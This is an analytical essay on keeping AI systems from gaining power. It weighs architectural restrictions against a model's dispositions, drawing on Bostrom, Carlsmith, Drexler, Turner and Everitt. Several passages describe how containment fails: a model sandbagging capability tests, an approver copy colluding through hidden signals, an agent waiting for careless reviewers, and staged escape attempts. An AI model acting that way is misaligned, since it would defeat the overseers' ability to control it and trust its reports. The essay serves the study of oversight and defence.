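# Limiting an AI's opportunity to seek power and showing that it would not seek it

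## The two claims and the terms they need

Developers can keep an AI system from gaining power in two ways. They can set up its environment so that it has no means of gaining power, or they can try to produce a system that would not seek power even if it had the means. Writers on AI safety have made this distinction since at least 2014, and it matters because the two kinds of protection fail in different circumstances. In this literature, power includes money, computing time, access to accounts and machines, influence over people, and security against shutdown or modification.

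Suppose a company runs an AI assistant on a machine with no network connection and erases its memory after every task. For a year the assistant drafts letters, checks spreadsheets and writes short programs, and it never tries to acquire resources. Perhaps the assistant is a system that leaves resources alone. Or perhaps it had nothing within reach to acquire, and no later task in which to use anything it acquired. Both explanations fit the year's record, but they can lead to opposite predictions about what the assistant will do once the company connects the machine to the internet.

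### Policy, architecture and power-seeking

The phrase "the AI" can cover two things that the example requires us to distinguish. The *policy* is the rule that turns what an agent observes into what it does. In a present-day assistant, the policy is a trained model that takes in text and tool output and produces words and commands. The *architecture* is everything that developers build around the policy and that determines its tools, permissions, memory, running time, division of tasks and required approvals. (Machine-learning engineers often use "architecture" for the internal layout of a neural network, which is not the meaning here.) The missing network connection and the erased memory belong to the architecture. The company could restore both without altering the model, and it could put a different model on the same sealed machine.

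*Power-seeking* is acting to gain or keep resources, access or influence beyond what the agent's operators authorised. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) lists many examples, including breaking out of a contained environment, making backup copies, misleading people about one's goals and resisting shutdown. An assistant that spends its allotted budget on computing time is not seeking power in this sense, because someone authorised the spending. A harmful fault is not necessarily power-seeking either. Carlsmith describes a system that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of the two towns it should supply. People may suffer badly, but the system has not tried to extend or keep its control. Carlsmith's definition is somewhat narrower than the one above, because it covers only behaviour that stems from a problem with the system's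 objectives. The definition above leaves the cause open, which is more convenient when the cause is in dispute.

### Why many different goals make power useful

People who expect the assistant to try to acquire resources, even though nobody gave it that goal, usually argue that doing so would be an *instrumental goal*, something an agent pursues because it helps to reach a further goal. For someone saving for a house, money is an instrumental goal. A *final goal* is one that the agent pursues for its own sake.

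Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a system with harmless goals can still be harmful. He said that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, among other things, unless designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, adopted the underlying idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for example, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

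Bostrom called his version the instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate goals because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Acquiring resources is one such goal. Almost any outcome takes materials, energy, time or computation to bring about, and having more of these usually makes the outcome more likely or lets the agent check that it happened. An agent good at working out how to achieve its goals will tend to notice this, which gives it a reason to acquire more resources, whatever its final goal is.

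Even an agent with a modest aim may have a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use further resources to verify the count repeatedly. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has no reason to stop as long as checking has no downside for it and no other action has higher expected value.

Carlsmith describes a small experiment that shows something like this in a trained system. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The agents were rewarded only for seeing or not being seen, but they learned to take the blocks and ramps and lock them in place, because control over these objects affected who won. Carlsmith grants that it is unclear how much planning this involved, and nobody was trying to discourage the behavior.

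The thesis's defenders acknowledge its limits. Bostrom notes that seeking resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to acquire or use them, or whose competitors have already secured what there is. Carlsmith treats the connection between flawed objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim that could be false of a particular system, for instance one whose training led it never to consider plans that involve taking power. He also answers the objection that most people are not especially hungry for power. Few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, he argues, because the likely reward is too small for the effort, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

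The cheque example is relevant to the assistant because it shows that an agent's restraint can depend on how hard power is to get, even when its aims stay the same. The convergence argument therefore does not predict that the assistant would start collecting resources once it had a network connection. But it does remove one reason for confidence, the idea that a system that only wants to finish spreadsheets could have no reason to collect resources. Whether a particular policy has an incentive to seek power in a particular situation is a separate question, and "incentive" has several senses.

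### Bostrom's division and Carlsmith's

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides proposals for controlling a very capable AI into two kinds. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, explains *capability control* as avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. Its companion, *Superintelligence 14*, explains *motivation selection* as choosing what the AI wants to do. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (2014), a commentary on the same chapter, adds that capability control should leave the system unable to threaten people "whatever its motivations might be".

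That gloss fits some of the methods under the heading better than others. Boxing, which minimizes the AI's contact with the outside world, and stunting, which limits its faculties or information, both aim at safety regardless of the AI's motives. But Bostrom also classes incentive methods as capability control, and these arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation is in its own interest. A penalty deters only an agent that minds it, so relying on one assumes something about what the agent wants, and a different agent might not be safe in the same surroundings. Bostrom's two headings therefore do not quite match the distinction between "could not" and "would not".

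Carlsmith's 2021 report separates these more cleanly. When he hires Bob as a contractor, he removes an option by not giving Bob access to the company bank account. Payment and the law also give Bob reasons not to steal, which changes his incentives even where the option remains. In a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Carlsmith describes the larger division as one between *option control*, which means shaping an agent's options in desirable ways, and *motivation control*, which means shaping its motivations in desirable ways. In their extreme forms, option control would keep a system safe however bad its motivations were, and motivation control would let people trust it with more or less any options and any amount of power.

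Carlsmith thinks discussions of AI safety focus too much on these extremes. Societies reduce crime both by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong, and he expects AI safety to rely on a similar mixture. This seems right as advice about design, but the extremes are a better starting point for judging what someone has shown, because each corresponds to a claim with a definite scope. A developer who relies on a mixture also needs to know how much each part contributes, since each permission added to the architecture makes safety depend more on the policy.

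### The claims and their quantifiers

The *restriction claim* is that within this architecture no policy of the given ability could gain the power in question. The *disposition claim* is that this policy would not seek that power in a stated range of less restricted situations. Let *A* be the architecture, *c* the level of ability, *G* the power in question, *π₀* the policy actually in use and *S* the range of less restricted situations. Then:

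- **Restriction claim:** for every policy *π* of ability *c* or below, *π* running in *A* could not gain *G*.
- **Disposition claim:** for every situation *s* in *S*, *π₀* running in *s* would not seek *G*.

The restriction claim is about a fixed architecture and covers every policy a model running on it might follow. It has to be this broad because a model's ability does not determine its aims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goals it can have. Anyone who vouches for the sealed machine without knowing the model's aims must therefore allow for every aim a model of that ability might have. The advantage is that an engineer can argue for the claim by examining the machine and its permissions, without a theory of the model's aims.

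The limit on ability is just as necessary. Carlsmith observes that if Bob were a better hacker, the effort to keep him out of the bank account might fail without his employer knowing. A restriction claim that holds for this year's model may therefore not hold for a more capable model next year, even on the same machine.

The disposition claim is about how a fixed policy would behave across a range of situations, and it has little content until someone specifies which ones. "Would not seek resources if it had a network connection" is a much weaker claim than "would not seek resources if it ran a bank's servers". Carlsmith defines two ends of this scale. A system is fully PS-aligned (PS stands for power-seeking) if it engages in no misaligned power-seeking on any input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe, and practically PS-aligned if it engages in none on the inputs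 it will in fact receive. Designers then have to make the system's objectives safe on some set of inputs and keep its inputs within that set, though the second task matters less the larger the set is.

Practical PS-alignment differs from the disposition claim, though the two are easy to confuse. The architecture helps determine which inputs reach the policy, so the sealed assistant might meet Carlsmith's practical standard only because no input it receives gives it an opportunity to seek power. The disposition claim concerns inputs that the seal keeps out, and it applies to the policy with its current abilities. Similarly, Carlsmith's definition of full alignment does not require that a system stay safe under arbitrary increases in capability. If the company retrains the model, the new policy needs a new claim.

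Another difference is that the restriction claim is about gaining power, while the disposition claim is about seeking it. If an assistant spent the whole year trying to get off the machine and failed every time, that would not contradict the restriction claim.

The two claims cover different parts of a grid that has a row for every policy of the relevant ability and a column for every situation. The restriction claim covers the sealed machine's whole column, including policies that nobody has built. The disposition claim covers the assistant's row in the columns for less restricted situations. The company's logs come from the one cell where the assistant's row meets the sealed machine's column.

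### Four possible cases

This example compares two policies of equal ability on two architectures, the sealed machine and a networked one with lasting memory. *S* is the set of situations in which an assistant has a network connection and lasting memory. The mild policy finishes its tasks and leaves unauthorised resources alone in every situation in *S*. The acquisitive policy gathers computing power and accounts whenever they would help with a task. We assume that the seal is sound, meaning that no policy of this ability could get past it, and that on the networked machine some policy of this ability could acquire resources that its operators had not authorised.

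| Architecture and policy | Restriction claim | Disposition claim | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed, mild | True | True | No acquisition, and none if the company connects the network |
| Sealed, acquisitive | True | False | No acquisition until the company connects the network |
| Networked, mild | False | True | No acquisition, although the way is open |
| Networked, acquisitive | False | False | Acquisition once it would help with a task |

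Neither claim implies the other. The two sealed assistants share an architecture, so the restriction claim is true of both, but the disposition claim is true of only one. The two mild assistants share a policy, so the disposition claim is true of both, but the restriction claim is false of the one on the networked machine.

Both mixed cases have counterparts in the literature. Bostrom describes an agent that behaves well because cooperation is currently the best way to achieve its goal of calculating digits of pi. Its behavior changes as soon as destroying humanity would yield more digits. This agent resembles the acquisitive assistant on the sealed machine, except that it holds back because cooperating serves its goal rather than because it is blocked. Carlsmith describes the opposite case, which he calls vulnerability to motivations, where a developer knows that the AI could get through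 the security measures if it wanted to and relies on it not wanting to.

The restriction claim does not by itself imply that the AI would not seek power. For some ways of training a model, it could be true that a policy that has only ever worked on a sealed machine will never have learned to go after resources, but somebody would have to establish that about the training. The two claims also need different evidence. The company can confirm that its assistant is on a sealed machine by inspecting the machine. It is harder to find out whether the policy is the mild one or the acquisitive one, because both could produce identical logs for a year.

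## What an architecture takes away from an agent

The sealed assistant had very little *opportunity* during its year. An agent's opportunity is the set of outcomes it could bring about, given its capabilities and its environment. Carlsmith analyses an AI's options in the same way in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, a later essay in his series on alignment. He divides the environment into a local part, where developers mean the AI to work, and a broader part, the rest of the world. Better security inside an AI company changes the local part, while better international coordination against escaped systems changes the broader part by reducing what an AI could do once it was out. The architecture belongs to the local part, which developers control most directly.

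### A measure of opportunity

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proposed a way to put a number on this. They work with Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns a value to every state and stands in for a goal. Their measure, POWER, takes the best result that any policy could achieve from a given state and averages it over many goals:

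POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over R of [V(s, γ, R) − R(s)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, and *R* is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its weight that a reward keeps for each step of delay. *V* is the largest total discounted reward that any policy could collect from *s*. The formula subtracts *R(s)* because the agent is already in *s* and cannot change that reward. The factor in front turns the total into something like an average per step, which keeps it finite as γ approaches 1.

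Suppose an assistant can finish a report, copy itself to another machine, or take control of a payment account. Each option takes one step and leads to an end state where the assistant stays. If the value of each end state is drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, POWER is the expected value of the best of the three. The chance that all three values fall below some number *x* is *x*³, which gives a POWER of 3/4. With *n* end states it is *n*/(*n* + 1). If the company removes the network connection and only the report remains, POWER falls from 3/4 to 1/2.

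That drop is the same whatever policy is running on the machine, because *V* is a maximum over all policies. The 0.5 is therefore a property of the agent's situation, not of the agent. No policy can do better than 0.5 on average, though a poor one may do worse.

The measure has limits as a guide to safety. It depends on the chosen distribution of goals, and Turner and colleagues point out that a distribution concentrated on a dead-end state would give that state the highest POWER of all. It also takes no account of which outcomes are harmful. Had the company somehow removed the report and the copy and left only the payment account, the figure would also have been 0.5. A restriction claim therefore has to name the power it rules out. (The theorems in the same paper about which actions most goals favour concern incentives rather than opportunity.)

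POWER also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, which exaggerates what real agents can do. Turner and colleagues observe that there is a policy under which you pick the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore define a version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent knows about. They illustrate it with an environment that has five end states and a huge number of actions. Going left leads to a choice between two end states, both easy to reach. On the right, nearly every action leads to a third end state, and only two actions lead to the fourth and fifth.

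With uniform values, an agent that acts at random in this environment has an expected value of 1/2. One that has learned everything except the two rare actions can expect 3/4, and one that knows everything can expect 5/6. The environment is the same in all three cases, so an agent can gain opportunity by learning, without anyone granting it a new permission. Blocking the two rare actions would not lower the partly informed agent's expected value, so the block might look redundant until a better-informed agent arrived.

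### Tools, memory and approvals

Withholding tools and permissions from an agent prevents it from causing outcomes that require them. Without a network connection, for example, an assistant cannot open accounts, rent computing time or copy itself elsewhere. Withholding information has a similar effect. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) points out that a system cannot perform tasks that require information it does not have. The system may infer some of what is missing, but only within limits, as nobody could infer a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language. A component also cannot pass information it lacks to other components, however it encodes its messages.

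These measures leave one channel open, the work the agent delivers. The sealed assistant writes short programs, and if an employee runs one on a networked computer, the program may do things that the assistant could not do from its own machine.

Erasing an agent's memory between tasks rules out outcomes that take more than one task to reach. The assistant cannot begin a plan on Monday and continue it on Tuesday, or learn over several months which employee runs its programs without reading them. Drexler notes that developers can run fixed, memory-free copies of a system on many problems, so that each copy makes a single decision with no knowledge of what came before. But an agent can recover some of its memory if it can leave notes where a later copy will read them, and a comment in a spreadsheet might be enough. Erasure also doesn't prevent anything the agent could finish within one task.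 Limits on running time and computation rule out outcomes that take too many steps.

Required approvals remove an outcome only if the approver would recognise it and refuse it in time. Drexler distinguishes people who take part in a process, and may slow it down, from people who monitor it from outside. Someone who must approve an action beforehand can block it, whereas a monitor who reads the logs afterwards can only limit the damage. Carlsmith notes that oversight may be too expensive to apply to every action and too slow to stop a quick sequence of them. If reviewers check a random tenth of the assistant's actions and some harmful outcome takes three actions, the chance that they check none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%.

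Approval has an advantage over fixed barriers. Carlsmith compares oversight to the guards in a prison and other kinds of hardening to the bars. The designer of the bars has to anticipate every way out, while a guard only has to recognise an escape when it happens.

### Dividing the work

Drexler's main proposal, Comprehensive AI Services, is to divide the work among many systems with bounded tasks instead of giving it to one general agent. One of these services is developing new services, so the collection can in principle do anything a general agent could.

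His example is engineering design. One component talks with the client and turns requests into an informal description. Another turns that description into a technical specification. The core of the system proposes designs, simulates them and scores them against the specification, and a design must pass screening before anyone builds it. This arrangement can prevent outcomes that would require several abilities in one component. For a hidden feature to be built, for instance, the component that proposes designs would have to include it, and the design would then have to pass both simulation and screening with the feature in it.

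The components might cooperate to do that, but Drexler argues that such collusion is fragile. It is harder when there are many dissimilar systems with no shared history, when each makes a single decision and mostly cannot see what the others do, and when any one of them could spoil the plan by reporting it. Developers can choose these conditions, and he thinks they often have practical reasons to, since diverse proposers and critics also produce better answers.

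Part of Drexler's case rests on a prediction about what training produces rather than on restriction. He expects that pressure to cut costs will strip components of abilities and activities that their tasks do not need. Such a prediction cannot support a claim that is meant to hold for every policy. He also acknowledges that combinations of well-behaved components may behave unexpectedly, and that a collection of very capable services would make it easier for someone to build the general agent that the design was meant to avoid.

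*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years later, objects that the report neglected foundation models, large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The report could give the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. A model trained that way might know nothing about computer security or human psychology, whereas a foundation model assigned to check spreadsheets may know a good deal about both.

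This weakens the restrictions that depend on ignorance, but not those that depend on permissions, memory or time. Drexler gave part of a reply in the 2019 report, arguing that a translation system can draw on very wide knowledge while doing nothing but translating text. In later work, Drexler argues that language models can readily play the diverse roles that a divided system needs. Drexler's proposal for "open agencies" combines human guidance with AI systems that plan and carry out the work. Giving one model several roles is much cheaper than training several specialists, but it makes the components more alike, which Drexler says is one of the conditions that make collusion easier.

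### What a sound restriction proves

A restriction claim covers every policy up to the stated ability, so if the restriction holds, the policy actually in use cannot gain the named power, even if it constantly searches for a way around the restriction. This appeals to Drexler, who argued in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (January 2025) that people will need advanced AI to make AI safe but do not have to trust it.

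The conclusion covers only the named power. A sealed assistant can still put a serious mistake in a spreadsheet, even deliberately.

Engineers can support a restriction claim by inspecting the system, by proving properties of its software where possible, and by what Carlsmith calls stress-testing, in which a team of people or AI systems tries to defeat the restrictions. Because the attackers are known to be hostile, engineers can test the architecture without settling what the model wants. For this to work, the attackers need abilities comparable to the model's and must use them fully, in a setting that resembles the real one. Some attacks are too dangerous to attempt in full. Carlsmith suggests that if an escape would take five steps, the team can try each step separately while developers make sure that no success leads to an actual escape. A successful attack refutes the claim, while a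 failed attack is weaker evidence in its favor because the model might find a route that the team missed.

### Strategies nobody foresaw

Carlsmith considers this last possibility the central difficulty with restriction. A sufficiently advanced AI might use strategies that humans could not have thought of beforehand, or could not recognise as dangerous even while watching them. Humans may therefore fail to block such a strategy when they design the barriers, or may approve it because they do not see the danger. He says this is why writers on alignment have traditionally distrusted plans that rely mainly on confinement, and he quotes Bostrom's prediction about a confined superintelligence that "sooner or later, it will out."

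The objection concerns the word "every" in the restriction claim. An engineer who lists possible ways out and closes them has shown that no policy can use those ways. To conclude that no policy can get out at all, she must also assume that the list is complete, which is harder to believe the more capable the policies are. A formal proof about the software does not need the list, but it depends on an accurate description of the software and the machine, and it does not cover the people who use them.

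Carlsmith accepts much of this for superintelligent systems. Limiting their capabilities can go only so far, because by his definition a superintelligence is vastly better than humans at every cognitive task. Securing their environment would probably take superhuman help, and people would need some reason to trust the helpers. But he thinks restrictions are much more promising for weaker systems, whose strategies are more limited. If humans could at least recognise every strategy such a system might use, the problem as he frames it would disappear. He hopes for a period in which AI systems can help greatly with safety research but cannot overpower humanity's countermeasures. People could use that help to prepare for more capable systems.

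This reply seems right, but "weaker than a superintelligence" covers a wide range of systems. Carlsmith himself warns that AI abilities are likely to be uneven, so a system that is ordinary in most respects might still find strategies that humans cannot detect. Whether a particular restriction holds therefore depends on the model's ability at the tasks that could defeat it, such as finding software flaws or persuading staff, and not on its general ability. He also argues that imperfect restrictions can help even against a superintelligence, because an AI that is less likely to succeed has less reason to try. That argument may be sound, but it depends on how the AI weighs its chances, so it is no longer purely a claim about restrictions.

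### Where a restriction claim depends on the policy

The restriction claim assumes a limit on the model's ability, and that limit can rest on an unnoticed assumption about its disposition. Suppose a company tests its assistant, finds that it is poor at breaking into computer systems, and builds barriers that would stop any policy at that level. The barriers may be adequate for that level, but the company measured it from the model's performance on the test, and the model may have deliberately done worse than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. The conclusion that the barriers will hold therefore depends on the premise that the model performed as well as it could, which is a claim about how the policy behaves when doing well might be to its disadvantage. That premise is least reliable for a policy disposed to escape, which is the kind the restriction is supposed to contain.

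Developers can reduce this dependence but not remove it. Carlsmith suggests that they predict what a model should be able to do based on its training data, its other abilities and scaling laws, which relate performance to factors such as model size and amount of training. These methods do not require the model's cooperation on the test in question. Developers can also assume that the model is more capable than the tests showed and build stronger barriers, though this is less convenient.

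Requiring approval can introduce the same kind of assumption. Suppose the assistant may send a file out of the company only when a second AI agrees, and the second AI is a copy of the first. The rule prevents a harmful transfer only if the copy would refuse it. Both AIs have the same policy, so if the assistant is inclined to seek power, the copy is too. An engineer can inspect the system and confirm that every transfer needs approval, but this doesn't tell her which transfers the copy will approve.

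Carlsmith describes labour as trusted when people can assume that it is not scheming against their safety efforts. Humans and very weak AI systems are his standard examples, and another copy of the model under supervision is his standard example of untrusted labour. He lists several ways to make collusion harder:

- Trusted reviewers can check some of the same outputs.
- Developers can plant artificial bad outputs to see whether the approver reports them.
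- They can restrict communication between the two systems.
- They can reword outputs before review, to disrupt hidden signals.

The planted outputs give useful evidence, but a copy that could distinguish them from real ones might report only the planted ones. Carlsmith thinks such measures may work for weaker systems but calls relying on them with a superintelligence "an extremely dicey game."

Drexler is much more optimistic than Carlsmith, and says that even superintelligent systems would recognise collusion as risky if they knew that very different systems were judging them. They disagree less than this suggests, because Drexler's argument requires diverse components, while Carlsmith worries most about components that are copies. Neither gives much reason to rely on approval by a copy. A similar problem arises when developers ask an untrusted AI to search their defences for weaknesses,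 since it might not report everything it finds.

### Combining the two risks

Most real restrictions are neither perfect nor useless, so the risk depends on both the architecture and the policy. For a policy to gain unauthorised power by seeking it, the policy must seek power and the limit must fail:

P(gains power) = P(seeks power) × P(limit fails, given that the policy seeks power)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 10% of the policies a company might end up with would seek power, and that the limit has a 1% chance of failing over a year regardless of which policy is running. The risk that the policy seeks power and the limit fails is then 10% of 1%, or 0.1%. But a policy that seeks power may look for gaps, wait for a careless reviewer or act when monitoring is down. If this raises the chance of failure under such a policy to 8%, the combined risk is 0.8%, eight times as high.

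A company could easily miss the difference. If the limit fails 1% of the time with the other 90% of policies, the average failure rate over all of them is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. Multiplying this average by 10% gives 0.17%, which is less than a quarter of the true figure of 0.8%. The company needs to know how often the limit fails when a policy is trying to get past it, and a year of uneventful logs may contain no such attempts.

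The same calculation applies when a reviewer's approval is also required. If a human reviewer would stop half of the attempts that get past the limit, the risk falls from 0.8% to 0.4%. If the reviewer is a copy of the agent that would let all of them through, the risk stays at 0.8% despite the added safeguard.

The policy's motives affect the result unless a restriction is certain to hold, in which case the second factor is zero. In this example, someone who assumes nothing about motives must set the first factor to 100%, which gives a risk of 8%. Lowering the estimate to 0.8% requires evidence that only one policy in ten would seek power, and inspecting the architecture cannot provide that evidence.

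## What it means for a policy to lack an instrumental incentive

A developer may argue that few policies would seek power because the system has no incentive to. An *instrumental incentive* is a feature of a situation that makes an instrumental goal worth pursuing for an agent with given aims. But people also use "incentive" for what an agent with several motives would find worthwhile on balance, and for the reason a policy actually behaves as it does. A system may lack an incentive in one of these senses and have one in another.

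### What a situation rewards

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) analyse situations with *causal influence diagrams*. Each node in the diagram is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means the first variable directly affects the second. One node stands for the agent's decision, and one or more stand for utility, the score the agent is supposed to maximise. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it decides.

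The main example is a system that recommends posts to a user and gains utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them. The posts also affect the user's opinions, and a more emotional or polarised user may click more predictably. A chain of arrows therefore runs from the choice of posts through the user's opinions to the clicks, so the system may have a reason to change those opinions.

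In their formal definition, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable *X* if the following holds for every optimal policy:

E[U(X_d) | o] ≠ E[U | o]

Here *o* is what the agent observes before deciding, and *U* is its utility. *U(X_d)* is the utility it would get if *X* took the value that another decision *d* would have given it, while the agent's actual decision kept all its other effects. The definition therefore covers only what the agent could gain or lose through *X*.

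Suppose the assistant on the networked machine can write a report worth 6 points with its usual computing time, or one worth 9 points if it rents extra time. The company deducts 4 points for renting. Renting would give 9 − 4 = 5, so the best policy does not rent and scores 6. There is still an instrumental control incentive on computing time, because extra time without the deduction would raise the score from 6 to 9. So even a perfect optimiser may have an instrumental control incentive on something and still leave it alone.

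Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on *X* if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision to *X* and on to utility. Checking for such a chain requires no numbers. If there is none, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. If there is a chain, some choice of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual numbers may not.

A designer can break the chain on either side of *X*. For the recommender, Everitt and colleagues suggest breaking it after the user's opinions, by rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's preferences. The system would then gain nothing by changing the user's opinions, but it would still have an incentive to choose posts that the user likes. The predictions have to be based on the user's original preferences, or the incentive to change the user's opinions returns. A sealed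 machine breaks the chain before *X*. Extra computing time would still improve the assistant's reports, but the assistant has no way to obtain it.

When a developer says the sealed assistant has no incentive to acquire servers, this may be true only because of the seal. If so, it is equally true of the mild policy and the acquisitive one, and it adds nothing to the claim that the assistant is restricted.

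The definition deliberately depends on opportunity. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticises an earlier definition for including events that an agent cannot feasibly achieve, which overstated the incentives shaping its policy. Everitt and colleagues use a separate term, *value of control*, for variables that an agent would benefit from setting if it could. A user's opinions before seeing any posts have value of control for the recommender, although no post can alter them. Servers also have value of control for the sealed assistant. The seal does not remove that value, so value of control is the more useful concept for predicting what might happen once the company connects the network.

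These diagrams show which incentives are possible but not how strong they are, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. Drawing one requires knowing what causes what. The analysis also assumes that the policy is optimal for the utility in the diagram. A designer can label the utility node "accuracy of the spreadsheet", but training may have produced a model that pursues something else.

### The balance of several motives

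Even if the label is right about one of the agent's aims, the agent may have others. Carlsmith thinks that people who appeal to instrumental convergence, including himself in some earlier work, have been too vague about how *some* incentive to seek power becomes a sufficient one. He compares the agent's best plan that involves seeking power with its best plan that does not. Which is better depends on how likely the agent thinks it is to succeed, and on four attitudes:

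- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would have after succeeding, which Carlsmith calls the pay-out.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or stealing.
- *Failure aversion* is how much it dislikes trying and failing.
- *Satisfaction* is how much it values its best alternative, which for an AI usually means behaving well.

He gives the example of an employee who could hack into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but she would have to leave the country and live under a false identity. She may want the money very much and still not try, because she likes her job, objects to stealing or is afraid of being caught.

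Carlsmith presents this as a diagram without a formula, and he does not assume that the agent strictly maximises expected value. The arithmetic below is one simple way to fill in his framework, with invented numbers. Let *p* be the chance of success, *A* the value of the pay-out, *I* the inhibition, *F* the loss from failure and *S* the value of behaving well. The agent seeks power if

p × (A − I) − (1 − p) × F > S

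Consider three agents that all lose 12 if they fail and get 2 from behaving well:

| Agent | Pay-out | Inhibition | Seeks power if its chance of success is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lax | 10 | 4 | above 0.78 |
| Scrupulous | 10 | 9 | never high enough |
| Ambitious | 13 | 9 | above 0.875 |

The lax agent has an incentive to seek power if 6*p* − 12(1 − *p*) > 2, so *p* must exceed 14/18 (about 0.78). The scrupulous agent would gain only 1 from success, which is less than the 2 it gets from behaving well, so it has no incentive to seek power even if success is certain. The ambitious agent has the same inhibition but would gain 4, so its threshold is 14/16 (about 0.88). The formula applies the inhibition only to successful attempts. If failed attempts incur it too, the lax and ambitious agents' thresholds rise to 0.82 and 0.92, and the scrupulous agent still never seeks power.

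None of the three agents tries to gain power when the chance of success is below 0.78. If an architecture keeps that chance at 0.5, the company cannot tell the agents apart by whether they try. At 0.8 only the lax agent would try, and at 0.9 the ambitious agent would as well.

The company could also keep the lax agent from seeking power without changing its inhibitions. If behaving well were worth 6 to the agent instead of 2, seeking power would not be worthwhile at any chance of success. Carlsmith counts this as a way of controlling an AI's options, because it improves what the agent can get by cooperating. The agent may stop cooperating if the arrangement ends.

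The "never" in the table depends on the circumstances, because the scrupulous agent's inhibition of 9 applies to a particular way of gaining power, perhaps one that requires deceiving a colleague. If wider permissions offer another way, to which its inhibition is only 4, its threshold falls to the lax agent's 0.78. This is how Carlsmith explains the traditional worry about a superintelligence that could take over the world easily and in many ways. Such an agent hardly needs to consider failure, and it can probably find a route that its inhibitions do not rule out. It would then seek power if it preferred the pay-out to its best alternative. But Carlsmith thinks such a route might be hard to find if developers could reliably instil rules against lying, manipulation, hacking and anything else that people would not approve of at the time.

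The balance also matters only if the system acts on plans and considers a plan to seek power. Carlsmith describes two kinds of case in which an agent doesn't consider a plan. Someone may never have thought of embezzling from her employer but would reject the idea at once if it came up. A guiltless sociopath may not have noticed that robbing an elderly neighbour would be profitable. Neither steals, but the sociopath's failure to notice is a mistake by his own standards, and a capable agent may not keep making it.

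### Why the policy acts as it does

Whether an agent acts in order to get power is a separate question from whether power would be worthwhile for it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott et al., 2024) proposes a test for what an agent acts in order to get. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for it if that other action were guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In one of the paper's examples, a man burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy someone else's car. He intended to get the money, because he would no longer want to start the fire if he were going to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, since he would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

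The test also covers instrumental goals. A robot whose job is to fetch coffee acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists being switched off. If any of these steps were certain to happen without its effort, it could skip that step, so it intends all of them. When an agent has several reasons that are sufficient only together, Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the alternative just as good. Their example is a donor who wants to help people, to look generous and to get a tax deduction, and who would keep her money if she could have only one of these. She intends all three, but she does not intend to receive the charity's newsletter, which is a side effect of donating.

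Ward and colleagues prove that their concept of intention has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a chain of arrows leads from its decision through that outcome to utility. But intention concerns why the agent chose its policy, whereas the control incentive concerns what would matter to every optimal policy. In the example of rented computing time, an agent that does not rent faces the incentive but does not intend to obtain extra time.

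Because a model's beliefs are hard to inspect, Ward and colleagues also offer a behavioural version, in which an observer makes the outcome certain and checks whether the policy changes. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game where the player should collect a coin at the right-hand end of each level. With the coin placed directly in front of it, one agent ignored the coin and kept running to the end, so collecting the coin had not been its reason for running. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course. Putting "coins" in the utility node would therefore have described the training objective correctly but not the first agent's goal.

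The method is harder to apply to language models. GPT-4 told a user with symptoms of a heart attack to call for emergency help, but when the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it instead answered his question about taking aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get him medical help. In another case, GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that the model had intended to teach him. But the added sentence, which was meant only to establish that he already knew, also named the explosive. That may have made the model recognise what it was translating, or made avoiding harm seem more important than being helpful.

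Ward and colleagues show that the behavioural version agrees with the belief-based one if the agent responds optimally to every such change and alters its policy only when it strictly gains from it. They say it is unclear how far language models satisfy these assumptions, but they think GPT-4 may come close enough for the test to be useful. A change in a model's answer is therefore some evidence about its reasons, and stronger evidence if the observer has tried several ways of securing the same outcome.

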